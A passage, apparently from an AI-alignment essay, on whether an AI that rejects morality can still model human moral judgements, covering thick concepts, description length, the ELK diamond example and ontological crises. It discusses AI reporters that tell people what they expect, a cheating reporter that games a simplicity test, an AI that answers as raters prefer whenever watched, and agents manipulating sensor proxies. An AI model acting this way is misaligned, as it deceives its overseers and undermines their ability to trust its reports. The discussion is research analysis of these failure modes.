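He also thinks that some of the apparent lack of pattern comes from ignoring context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee can be very different ages, but "old" is easy to apply once people know which they are talking about. "Selfish" may work in the same way. In a given conversation, people may call someone selfish if he puts his own happiness ahead of a gain to others that exceeds it by more than a certain amount. An outsider can understand that threshold without disapproving of anyone who crosses it. Even the use of "good" becomes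 easier to predict in a narrow enough setting. If a hiring committee values clarity and originality above rigour and carefulness, an outsider has a decent chance of predicting which candidates it will call good philosophers.

But somebody has to set the threshold and decide how much weight to give clarity, and these decisions are value judgments. An outsider who knows them can predict the committee's choices. When the committee considers an unfamiliar kind of candidate, the outsider has to work out how its members would extend their standards, and a record of past appointments may not be enough for that.

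### An observer who sees the point

Bernard Williams first heard the idea that nobody can pick up an evaluative concept without sharing its interest from Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, in a seminar in the 1950s. *Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin, 2017) distinguishes two readings of this idea. On the stronger reading, an anthropologist has to agree with the people she studies, so she cannot understand "lewd" unless she disapproves of lewdness. On the more modest reading, she needs only some general interest of the kind the concept serves, such as an interest in marking some behaviour as unacceptable. Kirchin finds the modest reading in Williams's own text, where the observer sees why people have the concept and can follow how they use it, but does not judge anything by it herself.

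So the premise that an outsider has only non-evaluative descriptions to work from is false of this observer, who can imagine the insiders' evaluations without sharing them. To see why Ana thinks it cruel to forget to invite someone to a party, the observer can imagine being left out and hearing about the party afterwards. McDowell's argument may still hold for people who cannot do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such outsider, who cannot engage, even in imagination, with the sexual morality behind the word "lewd".

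Kirchin gives two examples of how the anthropologist might proceed. In the first, a group has the concept "taboo", as she does, but applies it to different foods and games. She recognises the concept and only has to learn what the group applies it to. In the second, a group has a less familiar concept that Kirchin calls "schmaboo". It resembles "taboo", but it applies only to what physically disabled people do, it does not apply after dark, and the penalty is death. The anthropologist would never use this concept and may well be appalled by it. But she can work towards it from her own concepts, such as "taboo", "blame" and "limit", by imagining what she would do in the group's place and noting where its members act differently. In Kirchin's terms, she appreciates the point of the concept without sincerely holding the evaluation.

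The anthropologist can use "taboo" and "blame" to understand "schmaboo", but it is not clear which concepts someone who lacked "good" could use to understand "good". In practice she never has this problem, because she grew up calling things good and can start from there.

Kirchin doubts that an anthropologist could manage with purely descriptive concepts. A friendly insider might help her list everything the group counts as taboo, but Kirchin doubts that she could confidently extend the list once the insider had left. He thinks concepts such as "left", "chair" and "table" would give her too little to go on, even with a bare "for" and "against" added. He admits that his own account, which relies on imagination and pretence, is only a sketch, and he leaves it to others to explain how these produce understanding.

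Like Lenman's amoralist, an observer who doesn't share a moral belief may even catch mistakes made by people who do. *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* uses the example of infidelity. Accusing someone of infidelity evaluates what he did, but the accuser is wrong if he broke no agreement. A person who thinks infidelity is harmless can find out whether he broke one as well as anyone else can.

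Williams, by contrast, warned that people who step back from their customs and ask whether they are right to live that way may no longer be able to use their old concepts. He concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge". An AI might likewise accept error theory and then gradually stop understanding what Ana means. But the example of Alice, who stopped valuing fairness, suggested that people can lose a conviction and keep the concept. A. W. Moore, whom Kirchin quotes, also allows that people who can no longer make such judgements may still grasp the concepts "from without". That may be enough to follow what other people say, though it is less clear that it would be enough to anticipate them.

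### Simulating Ana

None of these philosophers discusses machines, but their arguments suggest how an AI could predict moral judgements that it doesn't share. It could model how Ana evaluates things, run the model on a new case, and record the result as her opinion, instead of looking for a feature that all cruel acts have in common. The AI would be simulating Ana's outlook, much as Kirchin's anthropologist simulates the group's outlook when she pretends to belong to it.

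Chess programs have long done something similar. A traditional program predicts its opponent's reply by scoring the possible positions from the opponent's side. It then tries to win by choosing the move that leaves the opponent with the worst prospects. The program has to calculate what would be good for the opponent, but it uses the answer only to predict the reply.

In the notation used for the wallet, let V(r) be the value that Ana sets on outcome r, in minutes of trouble, according to the AI's model of her. The AI uses V to predict Ana and its own goal U to choose what to do. The simulation leaks if V also affects the choice. The AI then in effect ranks outcomes by U(r) + λV(r), where its designers meant λ to be zero.

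If U counts only the minutes spent, a ten-minute trip to the lost-property office scores −10 and leaving the wallet on the floor scores 0. Suppose Ana would give up 30 minutes to see the wallet returned. With the leak, the trip scores 30λ − 10, so the AI goes to the office when λ is greater than one third. Ana would be pleased, but the AI may also have to predict what a thief will do, and the same leak would then add the thief's values to its choices.

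Programmers can set λ to zero in a chess program. A trained network has no separate goal to edit, so researchers would have to test whether modelling a belief affects the network's own advice. They might have it predict what a strict believer would say in many cases, then check whether its advice had changed. A model might also predict people's judgements without simulating anyone. Language models already predict moral verdicts quite well, but researchers can't tell from that success alone how the models do it.

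### What Evans-Pritchard kept

The comparison with witchcraft breaks down because Evans-Pritchard lacked only the belief in witches. He still had his own ideas about spite, injury, carelessness and murder, and he used them constantly. For example, he reports that Azande respond to witchcraft with anger, not awe. A man whose ground-nuts are ruined believes that someone ruined them out of malice, although he has harmed nobody, and he takes it as an insult. Readers who have never feared a witch understand this at once, because they would be angry too.

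An AI that accepted error theory would have to give up far more. If it stopped using moral concepts to evaluate anything, it would have no moral outlook of its own to start from when trying to understand someone else's. It would be like an anthropologist trying to understand "schmaboo" without ever having thought that anything was taboo or that anyone was to blame.

An AI with any goal already ranks outcomes, so it could start by representing Ana as ranking them differently. It could understand that she would give up half an hour to return the wallet to its owner. But a ranking of outcomes does not include the guilt she would feel if she kept it, or her resentment of people who keep lost wallets, so the AI would have to learn about both from people.

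It could therefore matter whether an AI learns moral concepts before rejecting them. An AI that had never had them would understand moral believers less well than Evans-Pritchard understood the Azande on his first day among them. One that learned them from people's writing and later decided that nothing is good would be more like a lapsed Catholic, who usually understands without being told why his mother is upset that he has stopped going to Mass.

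## How prediction and compression bear on keeping moral concepts

An AI that represents Ana's moral beliefs has to use memory and computing time to do so. If it thinks that nothing is good, it needs some other reason to represent them, and the obvious one is that it can then predict her better.

### One variable behind many signs

Suppose travellers leave things behind at Ana's station, and her staff sometimes keep them. The AI may want to predict whether Ana will call this wrong, whether she will blame a porter who does it, whether she would support a law against it, whether she would feel guilty if she did it herself, and whether she would protest if the railway allowed it. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, so to learn how often each combination occurs, the AI needs 31 probabilities. (The last one follows from the rest, since they add up to 1.)

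The AI could instead assume that Ana either believes that keeping lost property is wrong or does not, and that each answer depends only on this. It then needs one probability for her having the belief and two for each question, one if she has the belief and one if she doesn't. That makes 11 probabilities for five questions. For ten questions it needs 21, compared with 1,023 without the assumption.

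The variable also lets the AI use one sign of the belief to predict the others. Suppose the AI gives Ana a 50% chance of having the belief. If, as before, 80% of people with the belief would return a wallet and 30% of others would, it gives her a 55% chance of returning one. Then it sees her scold a porter for keeping an umbrella. If 60% of people with the belief would have scolded him and only 10% of others would have, the chance that she has the belief rises to 86%. The chance that she would return a wallet rises to 73%, even though the AI has never seen her find one.

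The AI can also infer some of Ana's values from others. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than their actions can reveal, but that their values fit together rationally enough for a machine to make such inferences. If Ana objects to keeping a lost wallet because its owner will miss it, she probably also objects to keeping a lost phone.

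A person's moral beliefs will not explain everything they do. A porter who is afraid of losing his job may hand in wallets and scold his colleagues for keeping them, whatever he thinks about right and wrong. The AI can add a variable for that fear to its model of him, but each added variable makes the model larger.

An AI with very different concepts might predict Ana just as well without any variable called "moral belief". Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's latent variables contain the information in its own. They assume the two agents make the same predictions about some observations, and that each agent's latent variables fully explain why those observations are connected. They prove that the first agent can be sure only if each observation alone reveals the value of that agent's variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium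 is an example. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it, and once you know the temperature, the details of one portion tell you nothing more about another.

A single remark would not reveal Ana's belief about lost property, because she might be joking. But a year of her remarks and conduct probably would, and so would the following year's. If her belief is also the only thing that connects what she does about lost property in the two years, the theorem applies. Any other model that predicts both years equally well and explains the connection must contain enough information to work out her belief, even if an engineer has deleted the label "moral belief" from it.

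Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds under small departures from the conditions. But they also point out that many sets of observations have no variable that meets these conditions, and they do not discuss moral belief. In Ana's case, the conditions might fail because she changed her mind between the two years, or because her conduct in both depended as much on her employer's rules as on her conscience.

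### Counting the bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to encode the data with its help. Dennett (1991) illustrates the idea in *Real Patterns* with a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. But if the picture consists of ten rows that each alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, with a few misprints, it takes far fewer bits to state the pattern and list the misprints. If there are too many misprints, listing them takes so many bits that stating the pattern saves no bits overall.

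A programmer can encode moral verdicts in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Is it wrong to keep this?" If the programmer treats yes and no as equally likely, each answer takes one bit and the whole record takes 10,000 bits.

Suppose that a model of moral belief takes 2,000 bits to state and predicts 90% of the answers correctly. Encoding an answer takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to that answer. If the model always assigns its prediction a probability of 0.9, each correct prediction takes 0.152 bits and each mistake takes 3.322. The record then takes 9,000 × 0.152 + 1,000 × 3.322, or about 4,690 bits. Adding the 2,000 bits for the model brings the total to about 6,690.

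Even odds are a weak baseline, because if 70% of the answers are yes, a programmer who knows only that proportion can encode the record in about 8,810 bits. The model of moral belief still saves more than 2,000 bits compared with that encoding.

A model of the processes in people's brains might do better. Suppose it is right 95% of the time but takes 50,000 bits to state. Each verdict takes 0.286 bits on average to encode, compared with 0.469 for the model of moral belief. That saves 0.183 bits per verdict, so it would take about 263,000 verdicts to make up for the extra 48,000 bits.

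| Verdicts | Listed one by one | With the model of moral belief | With the model of brain processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 2,469 bits | 50,286 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 6,690 bits | 52,864 bits |
| 100,000 | 100,000 bits | 48,900 bits | 78,640 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 471,000 bits | 336,400 bits |

Whether a moral concept saves bits also depends on what the AI is trying to describe. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares the concepts of language models with those of people by scoring each set of categories on two measures, where lower is better: the bits needed to specify an item, and how much items in the same category differ in meaning. "Wrong" might do badly on the second, because keeping a lost wallet and insulting a guest are not much alike. An older method, the information bottleneck, measures how much information a category preserves about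 another variable. If that variable is how people will react, "wrong" does well, since people resent both acts. So an AI would probably form the concept if it had to predict complaints, but might never do so if it sorted acts by resemblance.

### Moral facts and moral beliefs

These savings come from using "wrong" ascriptively, to describe what people believe, so they do not show that the AI should itself believe that anything is wrong. An outsider can predict Zande witchcraft accusations in the same way, without believing in witches.

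Morality is a less clear case, because an efficient model of many believers may contain something that looks like a list of moral facts. Suppose a town has 1,000 inhabitants. If the AI stores a separate 2,000-bit model of each person's moral beliefs, it needs two million bits. If most people agree, it can instead store one common model plus 100 bits of personal differences for each inhabitant, for a total of 102,000 bits. The common model labels acts "wrong" without referring to any particular person.

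An error theorist can treat a moral concept in the AI's model as a summary of local opinion, while a realist may think it roughly records moral facts that the inhabitants have noticed. Both interpretations require storing the same bits, so description length gives no reason to prefer either. It would be a reason to posit moral facts only if they helped to predict something that people's beliefs, and the causes of those beliefs, did not. Harman and Sturgeon disagreed about whether moral facts do this.

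Joyce discusses reasons that are supposed to hold whatever people want. If the AI represents Ana as believing in such reasons, it can predict that she won't excuse a porter for taking the umbrella just because he says he wanted it. Adding the reasons to the AI's own account of what exists would make that account longer without predicting anything new.

Dennett makes a similar point about astrology, whose followers see elaborate patterns in events. He says nobody has got rich by betting on these patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". A bookmaker should therefore ignore horoscopes, but a wedding planner with superstitious clients needs to know what their horoscopes predict.

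### When the concept would leave the model of believers

An AI that has nothing to do with people doesn't need a variable for their moral beliefs. In the example above, the model of moral belief takes up more space than it saves unless it encodes at least about 3,800 verdicts. A program that controls the pumps in a reservoir may never encounter one unless it floods someone's property.

At the other extreme, an AI with enough data and computing power might replace the concept with something more accurate. The threshold of 263,000 verdicts is low for a machine that learns from an enormous collection of text. But text contains very few brain measurements, and the calculation leaves out both the difficulty of obtaining them and the time needed to run the model. If a model of brain processes needs an hour for each prediction, its prediction about whether Ana will hand in the wallet will arrive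 after she has done so.

The AI might also drop the concept if everyone accepted error theory and stopped calling things wrong. A variable for moral belief would then predict nothing about living people, though the AI might keep it for reading old novels and court records, as historians keep "phlogiston". But people would probably still resent thieves, feel bad about cheating their friends and want laws against fraud. The AI would need a variable that connected these reactions, and it might differ from the old one only in leaving out belief in moral facts.

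In all these cases, whether the AI drops moral concepts from its model of human believers depends on what it has to predict and on its computing resources. Error theory gives it a reason to drop them only if the theory changes what people believe.

### Churchland and Dennett

Some philosophers expect science to do away with the concept of belief. Paul Churchland, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), argues that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of human behavior, and probably a false one. Given the sentence "Ana believes that keeping the wallet is wrong", an error theorist objects to the claim Ana accepts about the wallet, while Churchland objects to describing her as believing anything.

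Churchland grants that people predict one another remarkably well with this theory. One of its laws is that someone who fears that something is true wants it to be false. But he argues that the theory explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how infants learn, that it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and that its categories do not seem to match anything in neuroscience. He therefore expects neuroscience to replace the concept of belief, as chemistry replaced the alchemists' spirits, rather than discover what beliefs are made of.

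Churchland objects to the defence that "belief" only summarises how a person tends to behave and so doesn't have to match anything in the brain. An alchemist, he answers, could have defended his spirits in the same way, by saying that "ensouled by mercury" meant only that a substance tended to shine and to melt when heated. Churchland thinks phlogiston could be saved just as easily, so the defence gives little reason to keep the concept of belief.

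He also imagines how people might stop thinking of one another as having beliefs. In one story, they connect their brains directly. He estimates that the cable of nerve fibres between the two halves of a brain can carry more than 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. People communicating at that rate might stop using sentences. An AI that had to predict them would then have little use for a variable such as "believes that returning the wallet is good".

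Churchland's view that there are no beliefs is hard to combine with moral error theory, which says that moral judgements are beliefs. If he is right, error theorists would have to restate their view in terms of whatever replaced beliefs. Churchland still expected people to judge some ways of thinking better than others, but to describe those ways in the terms of neuroscience.

Dennett agrees that beliefs need not be separate items in the head, but thinks they are real in the way that centres of gravity are. On his view, a pattern in data is real if it can be used to describe the data more briefly than a complete list would. He gives the example of throwing a brick at someone. Anyone can predict that the person will duck, because people who see a brick coming do not want it to hit them. To make the same prediction from physics, you would have to trace the light from the brick to the eye and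 then the signals through the nerves, and nobody could do that in time.

He accepts that predictions based on a sufficiently detailed account of the brain would contain fewer mistakes. But he doubts that people would give up an easy method for a laborious one just because it was more accurate. In another of his examples, Jones bets on a simple pattern and puts up with many errors. Brown has found a more complicated pattern in the errors that Jones ignores, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Jones may still make more money, because his easier calculations let him place more bets.

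By Dennett's test, the model of moral belief and the model of brain processes both describe real patterns, since each is shorter than a list of the verdicts once there are enough of them. The brain model's greater accuracy would not show that Ana has no moral beliefs. Churchland could still say that the simpler belief model works for reasons that have little to do with the beliefs it attributes to her. Even if he were right, the model would predict just as well, and an AI with limited time would have good reason to keep using it. Churchland was exploring a possibility, and neuroscience has not yet produced the replacement he had in mind.

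Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, connects Dennett's idea with research on learning, arguing that people acquire their everyday picture of the world by extracting real patterns from what they sense. The argument is about people, but a machine that learns to predict them has a similar task and might find the pattern of belief for the same reason.

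On Dennett's view, there may not always be a plain fact about what someone believes. This is a problem for an AI that gave up moral facts in order to deal only in plain facts about people. Dennett thinks that two interpretations of a person could be equally reliable in the long run and still disagree about important cases, with no further fact to settle which one gives the person's real beliefs. For example, one model might represent Ana as believing that it is wrong to keep a wallet, while another might represent her as believing only that decent people don't do it, and as wanting to be one of them. If the two models' predictions failed equally often, Dennett would let the AI choose whichever model was more convenient.

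### One classifier for two jobs

To predict Ana's verdicts, the AI needs a classifier, a procedure that here sorts outcomes into those Ana would call good and the rest. If the AI's goal favours mostly the same outcomes, the AI can use the same classifier to make its own choices. Let C(r) be 1 if the classifier counts outcome r as good, and 0 if not. The goal could then be U(r) = 30 × C(r) − c(r), where c(r) is again the number of minutes that r takes the AI.

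A separate classifier for the goal might take another 2,000 bits, which the AI saves by sharing one. But it needs extra bits to specify each case where its designers want it to depart from Ana's verdict. Picking out one case from 10,000 takes 14 bits, so 50 exceptions take 700 bits and sharing still saves 1,300. With more than 142 exceptions, a second classifier takes fewer bits. Exceptions that follow a rule need less space, because "disregard Ana's view about sums under ten euros" may cover hundreds of cases in a few dozen bits.

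Compression therefore links the two uses of "good", most strongly where the AI's goal agrees with the people it models. An AI that needs the classifier for its model of believers can also use it in its goal with very few extra bits. The drawback is that a change in the model then changes the goal too. Suppose the AI moves to a town where people think finders are keepers, and learns to predict them. If it has only one classifier, it will stop taking wallets to the office, unless its designers use another 2,000 bits to keep a copy of the old one. The designers might not mind this change if they wanted a goal that follows local opinion.

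Description length does not determine the classifier's weight in the goal. Suppose the weight on C(r) is 30, 0 or −30, and a ten-minute trip is certain to return a wallet. If the AI leaves the wallet on the floor, nobody returns it and the score is 0.

- With a weight of 30, the trip scores 20, and the AI takes the wallet to the office.
- With a weight of 0, the trip scores −10, and the AI leaves the wallet on the floor.
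- With a weight of −30, the trip scores −40. The AI leaves the wallet on the floor, and would spend up to half an hour preventing anyone else from returning it.

The AI predicts Ana equally well in all three cases, and the goals differ in length by only a few bits.

A more basic reason compression cannot choose a goal is that a goal that only ranks outcomes has no record to shorten. A longer model of Ana can be justified because it shortens the record of what she does. For a goal, only its own length counts, and the shortest goal gives every outcome the same score. If designers chose goals for brevity, they would get an AI with no preference among outcomes. They could instead list choices they approve of and look for the shortest rule that reproduces them, but that rule would be a model of what they approve of, and they would still have to decide whether the AI should act on it.

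### What is so and what people would believe

An AI with a good model of believers can answer questions by reporting what people would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worry about this in a non-moral case, where an AI guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera will show after each action it might take. A thief could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI may know this will happen, but people who watch the predicted video will see a diamond and be satisfied.

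They would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is really there. So they train an extra part of it, the reporter, to answer questions using whatever the AI has worked out. For training, they use simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator expresses the AI's own model of the world in human terms. If that model represents what is at each point in space, the reporter looks for the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
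- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the AI's actions, and gives that as its answer.

If people answer all the training questions correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score, so training on outputs alone cannot distinguish them. They differ later, when a thief fools the camera and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in training, the simulator scores better because it makes the same mistakes.

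Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions that are not "philosophically fraught" and that concern something "out there" in the world, so applying their contrast between a direct translator and a human simulator to morality is an extrapolation. If there are moral facts and an AI knows them, a direct translator could report that slavery is wrong in a society where everybody approves of it, while a human simulator would report that it is fine. But if error theory is true, the AI's account of what exists contains nothing that a direct translator could translate as "wrong", so the translator could truthfully report only that nothing is wrong.

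If error theory is true, training is harder than in the vault example from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". There, the direct translator and the human simulator get equal scores as long as people are right. But under error theory, people are mistaken whenever they answer that something is morally wrong, and the direct translator loses marks whenever it doesn't agree. People who train an AI on their own moral verdicts would then be rewarding it for telling them what they believe.

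Even some moral realists should doubt that this kind of training would produce a reporter of moral facts. According to Christiano and colleagues, one sign that an AI knows about something is that it predicts better by keeping track of it. If moral facts exist but explain nothing that happens, keeping track of them would not improve an AI's predictions. Sturgeon, who thinks moral facts do explain some of what happens, could be more hopeful.

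Developers also cannot count on a preference for simple models to select the direct translator, the reporter that answers truthfully, over the human simulator, which answers as a person would. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state. But a cheating reporter could pass this test by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this kind of cheating reporter is also simpler and faster. Moral questions may be such a case, because an AI that already models what people believe can look up the answer they would give.

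The bystander can avoid part of the difficulty by asking, "Do most people here think it would be wrong to keep the wallet?" That question has a factual answer even if no act is morally wrong, so a direct translator can answer it. The direct translator and the human simulator might still disagree, because people can be mistaken about one another. In the lost-wallet experiment, members of the public expected fewer returns as the amount of money increased, but returns rose. If you asked whether people are more likely to return a wallet with more money in it, a human simulator would repeat the public's mistake and a direct translator would correct it. An AI that only ascribes moral beliefs should therefore report what people believe, which may differ from what the person asking would expect.

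Changing the question does not reveal what the AI itself believes. Suppose one AI believes that keeping a wallet is wrong, and another believes that nothing is wrong but has learned which answer its raters prefer. If the bystander asks whether it would be wrong to keep the wallet, both say yes. If they agree on every question in training, no score based on those answers can distinguish them. Researchers would have to look inside the network or find a question that the two would answer differently. Such a question could be hard to find, since the second AI will give the raters' answer whenever it thinks a rater might be asking.

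## What happens to a goal when the thing it names does not exist

If an AI concludes that nothing is good but its goal is still U(r) = w × G(r) − c(r), it needs a value for G(r) before it can decide what to do with a wallet, and its new world model doesn't provide one.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the same problem with an example from physics. An agent has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent may now predict better than before, but it can't tell which outcomes its goal favours. The LessWrong forum's reference page on *ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of their aims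 no longer make sense.

A designer could avoid such crises by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors register, since a thermometer gives the same readings whichever theory the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfying because a reading is only a proxy for what the designer cares about, and the agent may try to manipulate it. An agent meant to heat a room could warm only the thermometer. Similarly, an AI that scored a point whenever a bystander called its action good could pay bystanders to say so.

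### From four places to five

De Blanc prefers to translate the goal. He looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several old states with a probability for each. The agent then scores a new state x by U(φ(x)), where U is the old goal.

The names of the states should make no difference to φ, only how the two models work. De Blanc therefore asks how well each model could stand in for the other. Start with a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict what an action would do, and translate the prediction back with a second function, φ⁻¹. (It may not be an exact inverse.) The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should expect the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, D,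 which is the number of extra bits it takes to encode outcomes with the approximate probabilities instead of the true ones. If T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ are the old and new models' predictions of what action a does, and A₀ and A₁ are their predictions of the sensor readings, he looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A computer search from random starting points found the translation in the second column below. The third column gives the scores for the agent's actual goal, and the fourth gives the scores the same translation would produce for a different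 goal, standing in the third of the four places.

| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation is imperfect. In the new corridor, a step left from place 5 leads to place 4. In the old model, new place 5 becomes old place 4. A step left from there leads to old place 3, which translates back to new place 4 with a probability of only 0.715. The mismatch is about half a bit. But the agent still walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

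De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The corridor is also an easy case. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on the subject for usually choosing examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The corridor still has a right end after the discovery, whereas an AI that accepts error theory has found out that there was never any goodness.

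### Translating "good" into a world without it

De Blanc does not discuss terms that correspond to nothing, but his method can be applied to them. It always returns an answer, because φ must match every new state with some old state, even when there is no real match. Thomas Colthurst (2013) objects that although U(φ(x)) "type-checks", meaning that it produces a number for everything that needs one, it probably isn't the goal the robot really wants.

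An AI's old model might have only two states, "returned, which is good" and "lost, which is not", while its new model has the states "returned" and "lost". The two models make identical predictions, so φ translates "returned" as "returned, which is good", and the AI keeps taking wallets to the office. Since the names of states don't matter, the AI's conversion to error theory counts as a change of label.

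A second AI's old model treated morality as a separate fact that no sensor could detect. Either it is good for wallets to go back to their owners, or it is good for finders to keep them. The model therefore had four states, two for a returned wallet and two for a lost one. When the AI drops the moral fact, "returned" could translate into either of two old states. Let q be the probability that the translation φ gives to the one in which returning is good. In the old model, carrying the wallet to the office changed the wallet's location but not the moral fact. The translation reproduces this with probability q if returning was good and 1 − q if keeping was, so the total mismatch is log₂(1/q) + log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits. This is 3.47 bits if q is 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 2 bits, when q is 0.5. The same is true for "lost".

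So φ splits both outcomes evenly. If a good outcome is worth 30, a returned wallet and a lost wallet are each worth 15, and the AI leaves the wallet on the floor to save ten minutes. It would do so even if it had once been 99% sure that returning wallets was good, because the method compares how the models work and ignores how confident the AI was about which state it was in. Both AIs made the same philosophical discovery, but this one stopped returning wallets because of how its programmers had stored the concept.

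Colthurst also thinks that an agent will rarely need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new model usually suggests the translation as well. Special relativity set a limit on velocities, but it also included a rule for combining them. The arguments for error theory are less helpful. Mackie's arguments from disagreement and from the strangeness of moral facts are reasons to think that nothing is good, but they don't identify what should replace goodness.

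### The envelope inside Mount Everest

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, adapting a case from Nick Bostrom, imagines a robot that never translates its goal. Its builders assumed that a platinum chest inside Mount Everest holds an envelope containing a procedure for ranking all the worlds the robot could bring about. The robot predicts the results of each action, makes its best guess about how the procedure ranks them, and chooses accordingly. Then it studies the region's geology and history, digs, finds nothing, and concludes that there is probably no envelope.

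A person in this position might give up on the envelope and follow their own desires. The robot can't, unless its builders gave it a procedure for doing so. It may have something like desires and intuitions, but it has used them only as evidence of what is written in the envelope. If it considers what to do in a world without the envelope, it tries to work out what the envelope's instructions for that world would be.

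Carlsmith describes two things that might happen next. The robot might produce something like an error message, or it might ignore the worlds in which there is no envelope. Which of these happens depends on how the robot scores those worlds. Let p be the probability that the envelope exists, and V(a) the expected score of action a if it does. If every action scores 0 when there is no envelope, the expected score of a is

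p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0.

Reducing p shrinks all the scores in proportion and leaves their order unchanged. If p is one in a million, the robot makes the same choices as when it was certain the envelope existed. Its options all tie only when p is exactly zero. But if the score without an envelope is undefined, the sum is undefined as soon as the robot has any doubt, and the robot would have stopped working long before it reached Nepal.

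A robot that ignores the worlds without an envelope when deciding what to do can still say truthfully that the envelope is almost certainly not there. It can then apply for funding to study whether platinum chests could be hidden in extra dimensions. Carlsmith suspects that a habit of acting on the unlikely case might eventually distort the robot's beliefs by affecting what it pays attention to and which arguments it takes seriously.

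An AI with the goal U(r) = 30 × G(r) − c(r) would behave differently, because its goal also subtracts the minutes it spends. Suppose p is now the probability that returning the wallet is good. The ten-minute trip scores 30p − 10, so the AI goes to the office if p is more than one third. The trip scores 17 if p is 90% and −4 if p is 20%. This AI stops returning wallets well before it is sure that nothing is good. If goodness were the only term in its goal, it would keep returning them however small p became.

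An agent that cares only about goodness, and assigns exactly zero probability to goodness existing, has no reason to prefer anything, including shutting down quietly. In a rough list of ways an ontological crisis could go wrong, Stuart Armstrong expected that an AI that couldn't affect its own score would become catatonic and fairly harmless. Readers who replied to him doubted this. One thought the AI would look for unlikely worlds in which it could still make a difference, or collect resources while it investigated. Another pointed out that parts of the AI, such as the program that manages its memory, might carry on with their own tasks and end up controlling the whole system. Armstrong worried most about an AI whose new goal resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to notice.

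Carlsmith doubts that people are like the robot. He is arguing against philosophers who think moral judgement makes sense only if there are moral facts beyond anything science could describe. Some of them think it quite likely that there are no such facts, but disregard that possibility when deciding what to do. Carlsmith imagines learning for certain that there are none, then coming across a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. He and a friend would still free it, then go home and bandage their hands. He leaves full error theory aside here, though he thinks a similar but more complicated argument would apply to it. He thinks that how someone reacts to the discovery depends on their psychology, not on metaphysics. An AI's reaction would depend on how its developers built and trained it.

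### Bob asks for the most good

Lukas Gloor uses the term "metaethical fanaticism" for deciding to make objective moral facts one's life goal and to settle for nothing less. In a dialogue he wrote to discourage it, a man named Bob has built a safe superintelligent AI and asks it to do the most good. The AI offers to work out what Bob would value if he had unlimited time to think and could talk to the best philosophers in history. Bob refuses because he might be biased. He wants what is truly good, regardless of what he or anyone else would think of it.

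The AI answers that this phrase doesn't refer to anything definite. When Bob presses it, the AI estimates a 0.2% chance that it is wrong in a way that would matter to him. Bob is delighted that the figure is so high and asks the AI to focus on that possibility.

Bob's AI is worse off than the envelope robot, which at least knows what an envelope is. Its 0.2% covers many ways it might have misunderstood objective goodness, and investigating them would take most of the universe's resources. It warns Bob that it might end up maximising something like entropy. Bob is confident that goodness has nothing to do with entropy, so he considers telling the AI to look only at interpretations that involve the wellbeing of sentient creatures. But then he would be relying on his own view of what is good, which he refused to do at the start. The dialogue ends with the AI asking whether he could warm to the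 idea.

One reader replied that a person can bet on moral realism less stubbornly than Bob, for example by thinking that things matter a million times more if realism is true, or by ignoring any probability below 0.01%. Gloor agrees that his argument doesn't cover these weaker bets, but with either one, Bob would still have refused the AI's offer at 0.2%. A factor of a million gives realism a weight of 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,000, against 0.998 for the alternative, and 0.2% is twenty times the reader's cut-off. Bob would accept the offer only if he thought things mattered less than about 500 times as much under realism.

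### Rescuing the utility function

Carlsmith's robot and Bob both keep a description of what they want after it no longer fits the world. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a site for explaining mathematics and AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends keeping the value and working out what it applies to in the new understanding of the world.

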